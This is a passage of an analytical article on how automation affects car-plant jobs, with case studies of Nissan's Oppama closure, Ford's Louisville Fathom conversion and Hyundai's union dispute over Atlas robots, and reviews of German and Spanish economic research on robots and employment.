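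Nissan then decided to fill Tochigi with cars from Kyushu. In September 2026 it announced that it would move production of two minivans there, the Serena from Nissan Motor Kyushu and the Elgrand from the neighbouring Nissan Shatai Kyushu plant. Japan Today's *Nissan to streamline domestic production, make minivans at Tochigi plant* reports that Nissan wants each plant to build similar models and expects to complete the transfer within several years.

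Moving the minivans to Tochigi would make room for the Note at Nissan Motor Kyushu. The Kyushu plant is already highly utilised, according to Fukuoka Now's *Nissan to move minivan production from Fukuoka to Tochigi* (2026). In the first seven months of 2026, Nissan sold 40,738 Serenas and 40,928 Notes and Note Auras. If output follows those sales, Kyushu will gain about as many cars as it loses. Most of the extra volume from closing Oppama would then go to Tochigi, even though Nissan is officially moving Oppama's work to Kyushu.

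Tochigi might still lose money. It built around 30,000 vehicles in the year to March 2026. Serenas would add about 70,000 a year at the recent rate of sales, and Elgrands about 23,000 at July's rate. The total would be roughly 123,000, below the 150,000 needed to break even. July's rate may also be unusually high for the Elgrand, since its sales had just jumped more than tenfold from a year earlier. Exports or new models could make up the shortfall.

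Nissan aims to build 1 million vehicles a year in Japan at its three remaining plants, up from some 700,000 in fiscal 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Nissan Eyes Production Boost to 1 M. Units in Japan* (2026). (Nissan's own production tables imply only about 558,000, so the two figures must count different things.) It has set no date for the target. On Jiji's figures, output would rise by 43 per cent, so output per worker would have to rise by more than that for the workforce to shrink.

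If Nissan really expects to sell 1 million cars, surplus capacity explains less of its decision to close Oppama. Closing Oppama would reduce Nissan's domestic capacity from an estimated 1.07 million cars in 2025 to about 830,000, and closing Shonan too would reduce it further. Building 1 million cars would then require extra shifts or equipment at the remaining plants. In that case Nissan must also believe that it can build cars more cheaply at those plants. It has said that moving Oppama's work will significantly reduce its manufacturing costs in Japan. But sales are still falling, so the million-car target is weaker evidence of why Nissan is closing Oppama than its idle capacity is.

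### What Nissan has offered Oppama's workers

Nissan counts about 2,400 employees at the plant. The Asia Business Daily's *Nissan to End Production at Japan's Oppama Plant by March 2028* gives about 3,900 for October 2024. The larger number may include staff at other facilities in the district, such as Nissan's research centre and crash-test site, which will stay open. The Japan Times (2025) supports this reading, as it describes the 2,400 as employees working in vehicle production.

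Nissan has promised to keep the Oppama plant's workers employed until March 2028, but their jobs after that are less certain. *Nissan considers job placement help for Oppama plant employees* (The Japan News, August 2025) reported that lower production made it difficult to find posts for everyone who wanted to move to Kyushu. Managers told the union that some people would probably go to other Nissan sites or other companies. The union replied that it would join formal talks only if Nissan provided a concrete employment plan for all its members at the plant.

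By November the basic plan was to offer all 2,400 workers a transfer to Kyushu, according to The Japan Times. Nissan and the union were also due to discuss extra retirement benefits and help finding new jobs. Managers planned to interview workers individually from February 2026. About 160 jobs, such as making repair parts and testing emissions, would remain at Oppama.

Some workers may prefer changing employers to moving across the country. Nearby companies are short of labour, and so many offered to hire people from Oppama that the Kanagawa Labour Bureau (2025), the regional employment office, set up a register for these companies. The bureau cautioned that nobody yet knew whether any Nissan workers would lose their jobs.

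The invented company gives a rough idea of how many posts could disappear. If a fifth of Oppama's 2,400 posts don't depend on output, moving the work could eliminate those 480 as duplicates. The other 1,920 vary with the number of cars. Sales of the Note and Note Aura fell 20 per cent between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, and a lasting fall of that size would remove 384 of these posts. A substantial investment in robots that cut variable labour per car by 20 per cent would, on its own, remove the same number. Oppama's actual share of fixed posts could be quite different.

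Some of the remaining jobs may not be open to workers from Oppama. If the Serena leaves Kyushu as the Note arrives, the people who now build the Serena can build the Note. New openings would be more likely at Tochigi, which is much closer to Oppama, or in Kyushu if the new compact car Nissan plans to build there sells well. A Nissan official told Jiji Press in September 2026 that the latest reorganisation was not expected to affect employment for now.

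Anduril, an American defence company, was in talks to buy Nissan's Oppama site, according to a June 2026 Reuters report cited by the magazine FACTA. People familiar with the matter told FACTA that Anduril was considering taking on the plant's equipment and workforce to make attack drones. Nissan has not confirmed the talks. A sale on those terms could keep much of the site's workforce employed, even as Nissan's headcount there fell sharply.

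## Ford's Louisville plant: 600 fewer jobs planned for a new assembly system

Ford is also shrinking a plant, Louisville Assembly in Kentucky, but it has a second, busier factory in the same city, whereas Oppama's workers may have to move 800 kilometres to stay with Nissan. Louisville Assembly built the Ford Escape and Lincoln Corsair, both petrol crossovers, until December 2025. Ford is converting it to build an electric pickup called the Fathom and plans to employ 2,200 hourly workers there, about 600 fewer than in the summer of 2025. Ford says the assembly time it expects to save comes from redesigning the vehicle and the line, with robots playing a smaller and less certain part.

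### Three lines instead of one

On a conventional assembly line, workers fit parts into a body that already has its pillars and door openings. To install a seat, they squeeze through a doorway with their tools. The Universal EV Production System, which Ford (2025) announced that August, keeps the vehicle in three open sections until most of the parts are in place:

1. One line builds the front of the vehicle, including the dashboard.
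2. Another builds the rear.
3. A third fits seats, consoles and carpeting on top of the battery pack, which doubles as the vehicle's floor.

The lines run at the same time, and the plant then joins the sections with bolts and adhesives, according to Kothari's *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*. Ford calls the layout an "assembly tree."

Two large aluminium castings, one at each end of the truck, make this possible. Lambert (2026) reports in *Ford casts 5,000 'unicastings' for Fathom EV truck in Tesla-style shift* that they replace 146 separate parts. According to Newcomb (2026) in *Ford Fathom on Track*, each casting is rigid enough for workers to start fitting parts to it without first welding a complete body shell.

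| Measure | Ford's stated change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 20% fewer | A typical vehicle |
| Fasteners | 25% fewer | A typical vehicle |
| Workstations in the plant | 40% fewer | Not specified |
| Assembly speed, before insourcing and automation | up to 40% faster | Louisville's petrol models |
| Assembly speed, after insourcing and automation | 15% faster | Louisville's petrol models |

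All of these figures are forecasts, and GM's experience at Detroit-Hamtramck is a reason to wait for production data. In Michigan Public's *Ford says it will roll out a cheaper electric pickup truck*, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid said most of the approach was not new. Tesla already uses large castings, and both Tesla and Chinese carmakers use the battery as part of the structure. These precedents make the cuts in parts credible, but they are weaker evidence for the three-line layout, which Ford believes no other carmaker has tried. Each truck needs one section from each line, so the slowest line limits output and a long fault on one can stop the other two.

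### From 2,800 workers to 2,200

Ford's *Worldwide Locations*, a list of its plants, shows 2,808 hourly workers at Louisville Assembly in July 2025. A fall to 2,200 would cut that number by about 21 or 22 per cent.

Some reports give a higher starting figure. Kothari (2025), in *Ford's EV Factory Of The Future Could Mean Less Pain For Workers*, put the workforce at more than 3,300, but also reported that Ford would offer buyouts or other jobs to about 600 people, which fits a starting figure of 2,800. The larger number is probably out of date. The plant had about 3,200 hourly workers in November 2023, according to Louisville Public Media's *Ford workers in Louisville vote against national UAW deal* (2023), and adding salaried staff would bring the total above 3,300. Salaried staff don't explain the gap in July 2025, because including them raises that month's total only to 3,061.

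| Date | All employees | Hourly workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 4,610 | – |
| 2020 | about 4,100 | about 3,900 |
| November 2023 | – | about 3,200 |
| July 2025 | 3,061 | 2,808 |
| June 2026 | 2,569 | 2,321 |
| Planned | – | 2,200 |

The first two rows come from archived versions of a Ford page, *Louisville Assembly Plant*, and the June 2026 row comes from a newer edition of Ford's *Worldwide Locations*. The plant lost about 1,100 hourly jobs between 2020 and July 2025, while it was still using the old line. That is nearly twice the 600 jobs the new system is due to remove. WDRB, a Louisville television station, reports that declining sales of the Escape had already raised doubts about the plant's future.

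### What a 15 per cent saving means for jobs

Under the break-even rule, if labour per car falls by 15 per cent, output must rise by about 18 per cent (1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18) to keep everyone employed. With no change in output, the plant would need 2,380 of its 2,800 hourly workers. Ford plans to have 2,200, so it must expect either lower output or a bigger saving in labour. If 2,200 people can build as many vehicles as 2,800 did, labour per car has fallen by 21 per cent, and output would have to rise by 27 per cent to save every job.

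However, Ford's 15 per cent refers to assembly time, which may not be the same as labour per car. For example, a vehicle might need ten tasks, each of which takes one person an hour. If the tasks are done in sequence on a single line, the vehicle takes ten hours to build. If three lines working in parallel each complete three tasks, and the tenth task then joins the sections, it takes four hours. Assembly time has fallen by 60 per cent, but the vehicle still needs ten hours of labour, so the plant needs just as many people for the same output.

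The open sections at Louisville let more people work on the truck at once. Newcomb reports that Ford can also put more people at each workstation, so it can cut workstations by 40 per cent while cutting workers by less. For example, going from 100 stations with two people each to 60 stations with three people each would cut the workforce from 200 to 180, or 10 per cent.

Annual output will be a better test. Ford hopes to sell 100,000 Fathoms in the first year, according to *Ford Wants To Somehow Sell 100,000 Ford Fathom EVs* (Kalmowitz, 2026). If 2,200 hourly workers built that many, each would account for about 45 trucks. That would be a 15 per cent saving in labour per vehicle if the 2,800 workers in 2025 built about 108,000 vehicles that year. If they built more than about 127,000, the new system would need more labour per vehicle than the old one. The first year is a harsh test, though,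 because production usually starts slowly, and the plant may be able to build far more than 100,000 trucks a year once it is running normally.

### Redesign and robots

Bryce Currie, Ford's head of manufacturing in the Americas, said in the company's *Q&A with Bryce Currie* (2025) that the new design would let Louisville assemble the truck 40 per cent faster than its petrol models. He said Ford then "reinvested some of that time into insourcing and automation," which reduced the gain to 15 per cent.

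If the old assembly time is 100 and "faster" means a cut in time, redesign cuts it to 60. Insourcing and automation then raise it to 85, so on this measure robots contribute nothing to the saving.

Ford doesn't explain why automation would add time, but one possible reason is that a robot's task still takes time on the line even when no worker is involved. Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit of time not spent on a robot's task requires one unit of labour. If robots account for 10 of the 85 units, people do the other 75 and labour per car falls by 25 per cent. If robots account for none, it falls by 15 per cent. The planned 21 per cent cut in headcount lies between the two, which is consistent with robots replacing some workers, but lower output would explain it equally well. Ford expects Louisville to have more automation in final assembly than any of its other plants, so the robots'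 effect on jobs may not be trivial.

Redesign saves labour more simply, by leaving fewer parts to fit. The truck's wiring harness is more than 4,000 feet shorter and 10 kilograms lighter than the one in Ford's first electric SUV. The truck also has half as many connections and cooling hoses as a typical Ford vehicle. These changes reduce the kind of work that robots do badly.

The castings replace 146 stamped and welded parts, but they probably save fewer workers than one would expect from that number, because robots already did most of the welding in American body shops by 1989. The redesign may eliminate more robots than people in the body shop.

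Louisville's headcount also leaves out the workers at Ford's Shelbyville Technical Center who make, trim, machine and X-ray the castings before they go to Louisville. A full comparison of labour per car would count these workers, along with those who used to stamp the separate parts. It would also allow for the switch from petrol to electric power, since some of the simplification would have been possible on a conventional line.

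### Work brought in from suppliers

Insourcing means that the plant does work its suppliers used to do. It adds jobs at Louisville, as Ford's move into parts production did at Highland Park in the 1910s, but it can cut jobs at the suppliers.

Ford has not said how many of the 2,200 planned workers would take over suppliers' work. If 150 did, the other 2,050 would be doing the work that once occupied 2,800. That work would then need 27 per cent fewer people, although the plant's headcount would fall by only 21 per cent. The 150 jobs would add to employment at Louisville but not necessarily in the industry as a whole, because suppliers might cut jobs when they lost the work.

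### What "secured" meant

Ford and the state both described the investment as securing 2,200 jobs. State of Kentucky's *Gov. Beshear Joins Ford Motor Co* (2025) describes these as "existing full-time jobs." Calling them secured implies a comparison with a plant that had no new vehicle to build after the Escape. The 2,200 jobs are a large gain over a closed plant, but 600 fewer than the plant had at the time. Part of the promise dated from 2023, when Ford committed to building a new electric vehicle at Louisville.

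Ford said it would "create or secure" nearly 4,000 jobs, a figure that combines the 2,200 in Louisville with about 1,700 at a new battery plant in Michigan. A year later, a company article for employees (Ford, 2026) called these 4,000 "new jobs," although more than half of them weren't new.

Kentucky approved up to $550 million in tax incentives for Ford, tied to an annual target of up to 12,000 jobs. Ford employed nearly 12,000 people in all of Kentucky, so the target must cover its operations beyond Louisville Assembly. Job growth at those operations could therefore offset the loss at the plant.

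### How 600 posts can disappear without layoffs

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said there would be no layoffs. The company planned to offer about 600 workers buyouts or transfers, for example to Kentucky Truck Plant across the city. In a buyout, a worker accepts money to leave and the company doesn't refill the post, which shrinks the workforce as attrition does, but faster. In a transfer, the worker takes an opening at another plant that might otherwise have gone to an outside hire.

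Ford has transferred Louisville workers before. WDRB reporter Otts described a move of about 550 workers to Kentucky Truck to help build more Expeditions and Navigators. When the receiving plant is expanding, as Kentucky Truck was then, transfers can preserve the number of jobs in the city as well as the jobs of the people who move.

This time the expansion has been smaller. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Louisville Assembly lost 487 hourly workers while Kentucky Truck gained 162, growing from 8,178 to 8,340. More than 162 people could have transferred, since Kentucky Truck also needs to replace workers who retire or quit, but the two plants together still lost 325 hourly workers.

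Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, had predicted that Ford's many operations in the state would offer opportunities to all of Louisville Assembly's workers. But Noble reported in The Detroit News that one of those operations, a joint-venture battery plant in Glendale, about an hour south of Louisville, was letting 1,600 workers go in February 2026.

Farley's promise also didn't cover temporary layoffs. In April 2025, union leaders expected about 2,300 production workers to be laid off during the conversion, according to WDRB, while the skilled trades stayed on. The laid-off workers would receive unemployment benefit and, once that ran out, about 70 per cent of their normal pay. They expected to return, so their layoffs were separate from the 600 lost jobs.

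### The plant in late 2026

The old line's last working day was due to be 17 December 2025, according to *Ford's Historic Louisville Assembly Plant To Shut Down For EV Transformation* (Kothari, 2025). By February 2026 contractors had emptied the building. The plant was not making vehicles in June, so Ford's count of 2,321 hourly workers that month almost certainly includes people on temporary layoff. By that count, about 80 per cent of the planned reduction had taken place before the new system built a truck for a customer.

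The conversion has taken longer than the eight to ten months that WDRB reported in April 2025. In August 2026 Ford told InsideEVs that the conversion was finished, then corrected itself and said work was continuing. Lambert described the plant as still in conversion at the end of October, by which time Ford had made more than 5,000 castings for testing and prototypes. In November Ford (2026) announced that the first battery cells from Michigan were on their way to Louisville.

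Ford plans to start building prototypes with production-quality parts in the first quarter of 2027 and to deliver trucks to customers later that year. MotorBiscuit reports that the union expects its members to return in stages as production increases. In June, Ford had 121 more hourly workers on its books than it plans to need, so it can fill most of the posts by recalling people and may hire few from outside. It could hire more if sales are strong or if it adds a second model on the platform, which it designed for a family of vehicles.

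## Hyundai's Ulsan workers bargain over robots before they arrive

In January 2026, the union representing workers at Hyundai Motor's factories in Ulsan, South Korea, declared that no humanoid robot could enter a workplace without its agreement. Hyundai did not plan to use any in production until 2028, and then in the US state of Georgia. After 60 hours of strikes, mostly over money, the union won higher pay, 500 new hires and a promise of information about new technology, but no veto over robots.

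### What Hyundai plans to do with Atlas

Boston Dynamics, an American company that Hyundai controls, makes the humanoid robot Atlas. Hyundai Motor Group, which also includes the carmaker Kia, presented its plans for the robot at a Las Vegas trade show in January. The group says Atlas can lift 50 kilograms, change its own battery and learn most tasks in less than a day.

From 2028, the group plans to have the robots sequence parts, or put them in the order the line will need them, at its Metaplant near Savannah, Georgia. By 2030 it wants Atlas to assemble components, and later to do heavier and more complex work. It intends to test the robot on one process at a time before using it across whole factories.

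The group aims to build 30,000 of the robots a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). In May it told investors that more than 25,000 would work in Hyundai and Kia plants, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* reports. The rollout will start in 2028, the target year for manufacturing capacity, and continue gradually after that, so some headlines were wrong to give 2028 as the date for all 25,000.

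The effect on jobs depends on how fast Atlas works. If each of the 25,000 robots did one person's work on each of two shifts a day, they could do the work of 50,000 people, more than the roughly 40,000 members of Hyundai's Korean union. At a third of human speed, they could do the work of about 17,000. Those jobs would be spread over plants in several countries, starting with the United States.

The cost figures in the news are estimates from outside the company. The Asia Business Daily (2026) cites a financial-sector estimate of about $130,000, or 200 million won, for one robot. The Korea Times (2026) puts maintenance at up to 14 million won a year. The union compared this with three workers who earn 100 million won each, which assumes that a robot works around the clock at human speed. The time Hyundai would need to recover the purchase price varies greatly with that assumption:

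| Work one robot does | Wages saved per year (million won) | Time to recover the price |
|---|---|---|
| Three people's | 300 | 8 months |
| One person's | 100 | 2.3 years |
| A third of one person's | 33 | 10 years |

These figures leave out installation, programming and supervision, so the real times would be longer.

### Robots in Ulsan or cars from Georgia

Atlas robots could reduce work in Ulsan by taking over tasks there. Ulsan could also lose work without receiving any robots if Hyundai builds more of its cars at an automated plant abroad. At the hypothetical plant with 4,000 workers, moving 40,000 of the 200,000 cars to another country would remove 800 jobs, the same number that the robots removed.

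Hyundai's union said in January that the company's Georgia plant could build fewer than 100,000 cars a year and that Hyundai wanted to raise this to more than 500,000 by 2028. The union took the planned increase as an "obvious intention to relocate" Korean production.

If each of the extra 400,000 cars from Georgia replaced one built in Korea, Hyundai's Korean plants would lose about 23 per cent of their output. This is the worst case, since some of the Georgia cars could go to new customers. The percentage rests on an estimate of Korean output drawn from the 2026 strikes, which stopped production for about 120 hours and reduced it by 55,200 vehicles, according to industry estimates in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). That is 460 vehicles an hour, or about 1.77 million a year with two eight-hour shifts on 240 days.

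US tariffs also give Hyundai a reason to build in Georgia, and could draw production there even if Atlas never worked at the plant. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hyundai's operating profit fell 30.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, after the tariffs were imposed, even though its sales rose. Any Korean jobs lost to the Georgia plant would therefore not all be lost to automation.

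### The dispute from January to August

On 22 January the union warned that "not a single robot can be deployed at worksites without an agreement." Jang Jaehoon, the group's vice-chairman, had already tried to reassure workers, saying at the Las Vegas show that robots would do dangerous and repetitive tasks and create new kinds of work.

In wage talks that opened on 6 May, the union asked for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI." Such a guarantee would let Hyundai install as many robots as it liked, as long as members kept their jobs and working conditions. It differs from a right of consent, which would let the union block even a robot that threatened nobody's job.

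On 24 June more than 86 per cent of the union's members voted to authorise a strike. (The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) reports more than 90 per cent, which is probably the share of votes cast.) The next day a state labour committee suspended its mediation, and the union gained the legal right to strike.

Partial strikes began on 13 July. By 21 August there had been 15 strikes totalling 60 hours, according to the Korean news report *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026). The day and night shifts each stopped for that long, so the lines lost about 120 hours. The last strike, on 21 August, was the first since 2016 to last a full eight-hour shift.

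Negotiators reached a tentative deal early on 25 August. Six days later, 61.55 per cent of the 31,166 members who voted accepted it. Another 8,472 did not vote, so 48.4 per cent of all members voted for the deal.

| Issue | What the union wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more |
| Performance bonus | 30% of the previous year's net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
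| Regular bonuses | An increase | No increase |
| Fixed salaries | Pay that doesn't vary with hours worked | Not among the reported terms |
| Retirement age | 65 instead of 60 | 65 if the law changes |
| Robots and AI | Guaranteed jobs and working conditions | Shared information, and 500 hires |

It is hard to tell how much of the strike was about robots. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, calls new technology one of the key issues that delayed a settlement. 최 says the main disputes were over pay, bonuses, the retirement age and reinstating dismissed workers, and doesn't mention robots. Hyundai could have ended most of these disputes with money, but an employment guarantee would have limited its choices for years.

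Estimates of what the strikes cost also differ. The Korea Times cites industry sources who put lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion), while Lee puts them at more than 1 trillion. Spread over 55,200 vehicles, the higher figure comes to about 42 million won each, a plausible average price for a Hyundai. The lower figure comes to only 18 million, so it probably covers fewer vehicles, perhaps because it dates from earlier in the dispute. The higher figure is the better estimate for all 60 hours. It measures sales rather than profit, though, and Hyundai could recover some of those sales by building more cars later in the year.

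### What the deal says about jobs

Hyundai and the union agreed to "transparently share information on new projects" and to respond jointly to changes in the industry. They will also "discuss" employment when Hyundai launches new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026).

Under the reported terms, managers don't have to stop if the union objects after such a discussion. The union may have further rights under its wider contract with Hyundai, which a wage deal doesn't replace, and it can strike again when the law allows. But no agreement in Ulsan gives it a say over robots in Georgia, where it doesn't represent the workers.

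The promise of 500 technical workers for the Korean plants is more concrete. Hyundai will hire 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028, according to the World Socialist Web Site, which also reports that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade. These hires will enlarge the workforce only if they outnumber the people who leave. If careers last about 35 years, roughly 3 per cent of workers retire each year. That is nearly 2,400 of the union's 39,638 members over two years. The new hires would replace about a fifth of them, so Hyundai could keep its promise while its Korean workforce shrank.

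### Layoffs, fewer hires or shorter hours

Retirement and hiring rules determine who bears the loss when a plant needs less labour. Suppose the invented plant's robots arrive over three years and output stays the same, so it ends up needing 3,200 of its 4,000 workers at the usual 1,600 hours a year. It hires nobody over the three years, and 3 per cent of its workers retire each year. The second column of figures instead assumes that the retirement age rises from 60 to 65 as the robots arrive, so nobody retires in that period.

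| After three years | Retirement at 60 | Retirement at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| People still employed | 3,651 | 4,000 |
| People needed at 1,600 hours | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Surplus | 451 | 800 |
| Hours per person if everyone stays | 1,402 | 1,280 |

With retirement at 60, attrition absorbs 349 of the 800 surplus posts. Managers can lay off the remaining 451 workers, shorten everyone's working year by about 12 per cent, or wait about four more years for further retirements. If they wait, the plant hires nobody for about seven years.

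A higher retirement age protects older workers' incomes but, like a promise to hire, leaves more people to share the remaining work. The union's demands on retirement and jobs therefore conflict unless Hyundai sells more cars or its workers put in fewer hours. Fixed salaries would make it easier to reduce hours, because Hyundai rather than its workers would bear the cost.

### What happened in German plants with works councils

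*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) tested whether worker representation changes how robots affect jobs. In Germany, workers in a plant with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council. The council must be consulted on new technology, a right much like the one Hyundai's union obtained. It also has legal powers not mentioned in the Hyundai deal, including a veto over individual dismissals that only a labour court can overrule.

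The economists used a survey of German workplaces to find plants that had installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired each production worker there with a similar one at a plant that had never used robots. The workers in each pair matched on sex, type of job, industry and whether their plant had a works council, and they had similar pay and experience. All had worked at the same plant for at least two years before the robots were installed. The economists followed 17,721 workers in 718 plants from four years before the installation to three years after.

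They then calculated the effect of a works council as a difference between two differences:

council effect = (*R* − *N*) with a council − (*R* − *N*) without one

Here *R* is the change in an outcome at plants where robots arrived, and *N* is the change at their matched partners. One such outcome is the share of workers still at their plant. Subtracting *N* from *R* removes trends that affected both groups. Subtracting *R* − *N* for plants without a council then removes the effects robots have whether or not a plant has a council.

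At plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay than their partners if the plant adopted robots. That is a large effect, given that about 12 per cent of production workers left their plant within three years. Robots brought no such gain at plants without a council. The effect on having any job at all was smaller, because many who left found other jobs. After three years, robots had lowered the chance of having a job by about 1 point for workers at plants without a council and had no effect on it at plants with one.

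Older workers gained most. A council raised the chance that someone aged 55 or over had a job by about 2 percentage points, while younger workers who left usually found work elsewhere. Councils also prevented pay cuts for people in routine manual jobs, whose wages were about 3.5 per cent higher than they would have been without one. In a later summary, Findeisen and colleagues add that councils limited the earnings gains of staff outside production.

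Where labour was scarce, councils made little difference to who stayed, because employers already had good reason to keep their workers.

Total employment did not differ between robot-adopting plants with and without councils, but the plants with councils kept more of their existing workers and hired fewer new ones. Some of the older employees' security therefore came from denying jobs to people who might have joined the plant. A hiring freeze in Ulsan would impose the same tradeoff.

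Plants with works councils had about as many robots per worker as plants without them, but a larger share of their robots worked behind safety fences, unlike the cobots in Detroit. The share of staff in training was about 5 percentage points higher in plants with councils before adoption and 14.5 points higher during it. Their lead in value added per worker grew from about 12 per cent to 30 per cent. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that having to keep workers discourages employers from buying robots that save little money. These comparisons cover fewer than 300 plants, and the economists treat them as descriptive rather than causal.

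The results on job security are stronger, but plants with councils also tend to be larger, more productive and better paying. The economists matched workers by plant size and found similar results when they allowed large and small plants to follow different trends. Some other difference, such as better management, could still explain part of the effect. The sample covers only first-time adopters and plants without robots, and it includes many medium-sized plants because many large ones had adopted robots before 2015. The results are thus a rough guide to a huge car factory that has used robots for decades, but they suggest that control over dismissals and training can protect workers even without a veto over machines.

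### How exposed is final assembly?

Humanoid robots could affect car workers more than earlier robots did, because they are meant for the assembly tasks that people still do. Two studies from autumn 2026 measure how much work robots could take over.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that existing robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. These tasks take up 34 per cent of all working hours. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

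By the union's numbers, Atlas would pay for itself within months, which is hard to reconcile with 0.3 per cent. Part of the explanation may be that a worker earning 100 million won costs more than most of the people a robot could replace. The union also left out the cost of putting a robot to work. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, note that deployment and integration remain larger obstacles than the price of the hardware.

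Their own index looks further ahead, to what robots might do if current research succeeds. They had a language model rate how closely each of 16 robot capabilities relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. An occupation's score is a weighted average:

score = Σ(*R* × *w*) ÷ Σ*w*

For each ability, *R* is the sum of its 16 ratings and *w* is how much the occupation relies on it. Production jobs, the group that includes assemblers, score 0.98 standard deviations above the average occupation. Transport and material moving jobs, which are closer to Atlas's first job of sequencing parts, score 1.01.

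These scores are weaker evidence about final assembly than they appear. One of the 16 capabilities is handling soft or unpredictable objects, which is the main difficulty with wiring, carpets and plastic shields. When Sartor and colleagues removed it from the index, occupations' percentile ranks changed by an average of only 0.7 points. Production jobs would therefore score almost as high even if robots never learned to handle floppy parts. The index also treats each capability separately, but fitting a part on a moving line requires several at once.

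Parts handling around the assembly line is probably the work most exposed to automation in the next few years, because Hyundai intends to start there and robots already do best in controlled settings such as factories. Fitting parts to the car is less exposed for now. Hyundai doesn't plan for Atlas to assemble components until 2030, and success at a fixed bench in Georgia would not prove that the robot can keep up with a moving line.

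Neither study can show how many people will lose their jobs. Sartor and colleagues describe their index as an upper bound on where robots could affect work, and it doesn't distinguish robots that replace people from robots that help them. Anthropic finds that wages and employment fell more in exposed jobs over the past 50 years, but imports and weak demand also hurt some of those jobs. An occupational index can't show which company's workers will lose out. Hyundai's Korean workers could lose work to Atlas, to the plant in Georgia, or to a rival carmaker that automates sooner and sells its cars for less.

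## Firms that adopt robots and their competitors in Spain, France and the Netherlands

Economists have found that manufacturers that buy robots in Spain, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom usually go on to employ more people than similar firms that don't. This doesn't show that robots add jobs to an industry, because growing firms are more likely to buy robots, and they take some of their extra sales from competitors, which then need fewer workers. In France, the competitors appear to have lost more jobs than the adopters gained.

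By the break-even rule, a firm that needs less labour for each product adds workers only if its output grows faster than its output per worker. That is easier for one firm than for a whole industry, because one firm can win customers from its competitors. A growing firm also needs more people for the work its robots don't do, such as maintenance, sales and most of final assembly.

### Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016

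In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) used an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturing firms. Every four years, the firms state whether they use robots in production. In the car industry, 16 per cent of firms used robots in 1990 and 55 per cent in 2014.

The economists left out firms that already had robots when they joined the survey, because the survey had no data on those firms from before they adopted robots. Of the remaining 4,446 firms, 644 adopted robots at some point and 3,802 never did. The main analysis also omits 70 adopters that started and stopped using robots more than once.

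In the raw figures for nearly 100 firms that stayed in the survey throughout, those that adopted robots by 1998 had increased their average employment by more than 50 per cent by 2016, while those that never did had cut theirs by more than 20 per cent.

Firms that adopted robots were already larger and more productive before they had any. A firm whose output was one standard deviation above average when it joined the survey was about 7 percentage points more likely to adopt robots later. Exporters were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to adopt them than other firms of the same size. Firms with many university graduates were less likely to adopt them, probably because robots could do less of their work.

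To allow for these differences, Koch and colleagues compared the change over time at each adopter with the change at non-adopters in the same industry. They also estimated each firm's probability of adopting robots, *p*, from its earlier sales, growth, productivity, exports and other characteristics. They weighted adopters by 1 ÷ *p* and non-adopters by 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), which gave more weight to the non-adopters that most resembled adopters. A non-adopter with an 80 per cent chance of adopting counted five times, while one with a 10 per cent chance counted 1.1 times.

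| Outcome | Change by the first survey with robots (%) | Further change four years later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 12.3 (3.9) | 11.9 (4.1) |
| All employees | 5.9 (2.8) | 6.6 (3.5) |
| Low-skilled employees | 7.1 (2.9) | 6.6 (3.5) |
| High-skilled employees | 5.6 (4.3) | 5.4 (4.9) |
| Employees at manufacturing sites | 5.1 (2.9) | 6.4 (3.5) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure how much an estimate might vary by chance. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the initial rise in employment could be between almost nothing and about 11 per cent.

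Koch and colleagues estimate that adopting robots raised firms' output by almost 25 per cent and employment by around 10 per cent. Output per worker therefore rose by about 14 per cent (1.25 ÷ 1.10 = 1.14). The firms still hired because total output grew faster than output per worker. Labour costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of the value of output. The economists found no reliable link between robots and large-scale dismissals.

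These changes may have taken longer than four years. A firm that first reports robots in 2002 could have bought them at any time since the 1998 survey, so the full rise in output could have taken up to seven years.

### Firms that were already growing

Suppose a parts supplier wins a contract for a new car model, then buys robots and hires 50 people to handle the volume. The contract caused the growth, but someone comparing this firm with a supplier that won no contract could wrongly attribute the growth to the robots.

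Koch and colleagues checked for this by testing whether firms had unusually high output in the survey before they adopted robots. With the weights applied, output was already 7.5 per cent higher, with a standard error of 4.9. They note that this isn't statistically different from zero, but it is more than half the size of the first increase in the table, so the test doesn't rule out that some of the growth came before the robots.

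Dutch evidence suggests that the problem can be serious. In *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), James Bessen and three colleagues found that employment and revenue grew faster at Dutch firms that automated than at those that didn't. But employment growth slowed markedly around the time the firms automated.

A hypothetical firm shows how both findings can be true. Its workforce normally grows by 5 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent at other firms, but grows by only 3 per cent in the year it automates. That is 2 percentage points more than at other firms, but 2 points less than it would have grown without automation. Comparing a firm with its own past removes any lasting difference in size, but not a lasting difference in growth. The Spanish weights reduce this problem by taking recent growth into account, but they can't account for a contract that the firm has won and not yet started to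 fill.

### Sales taken from competitors

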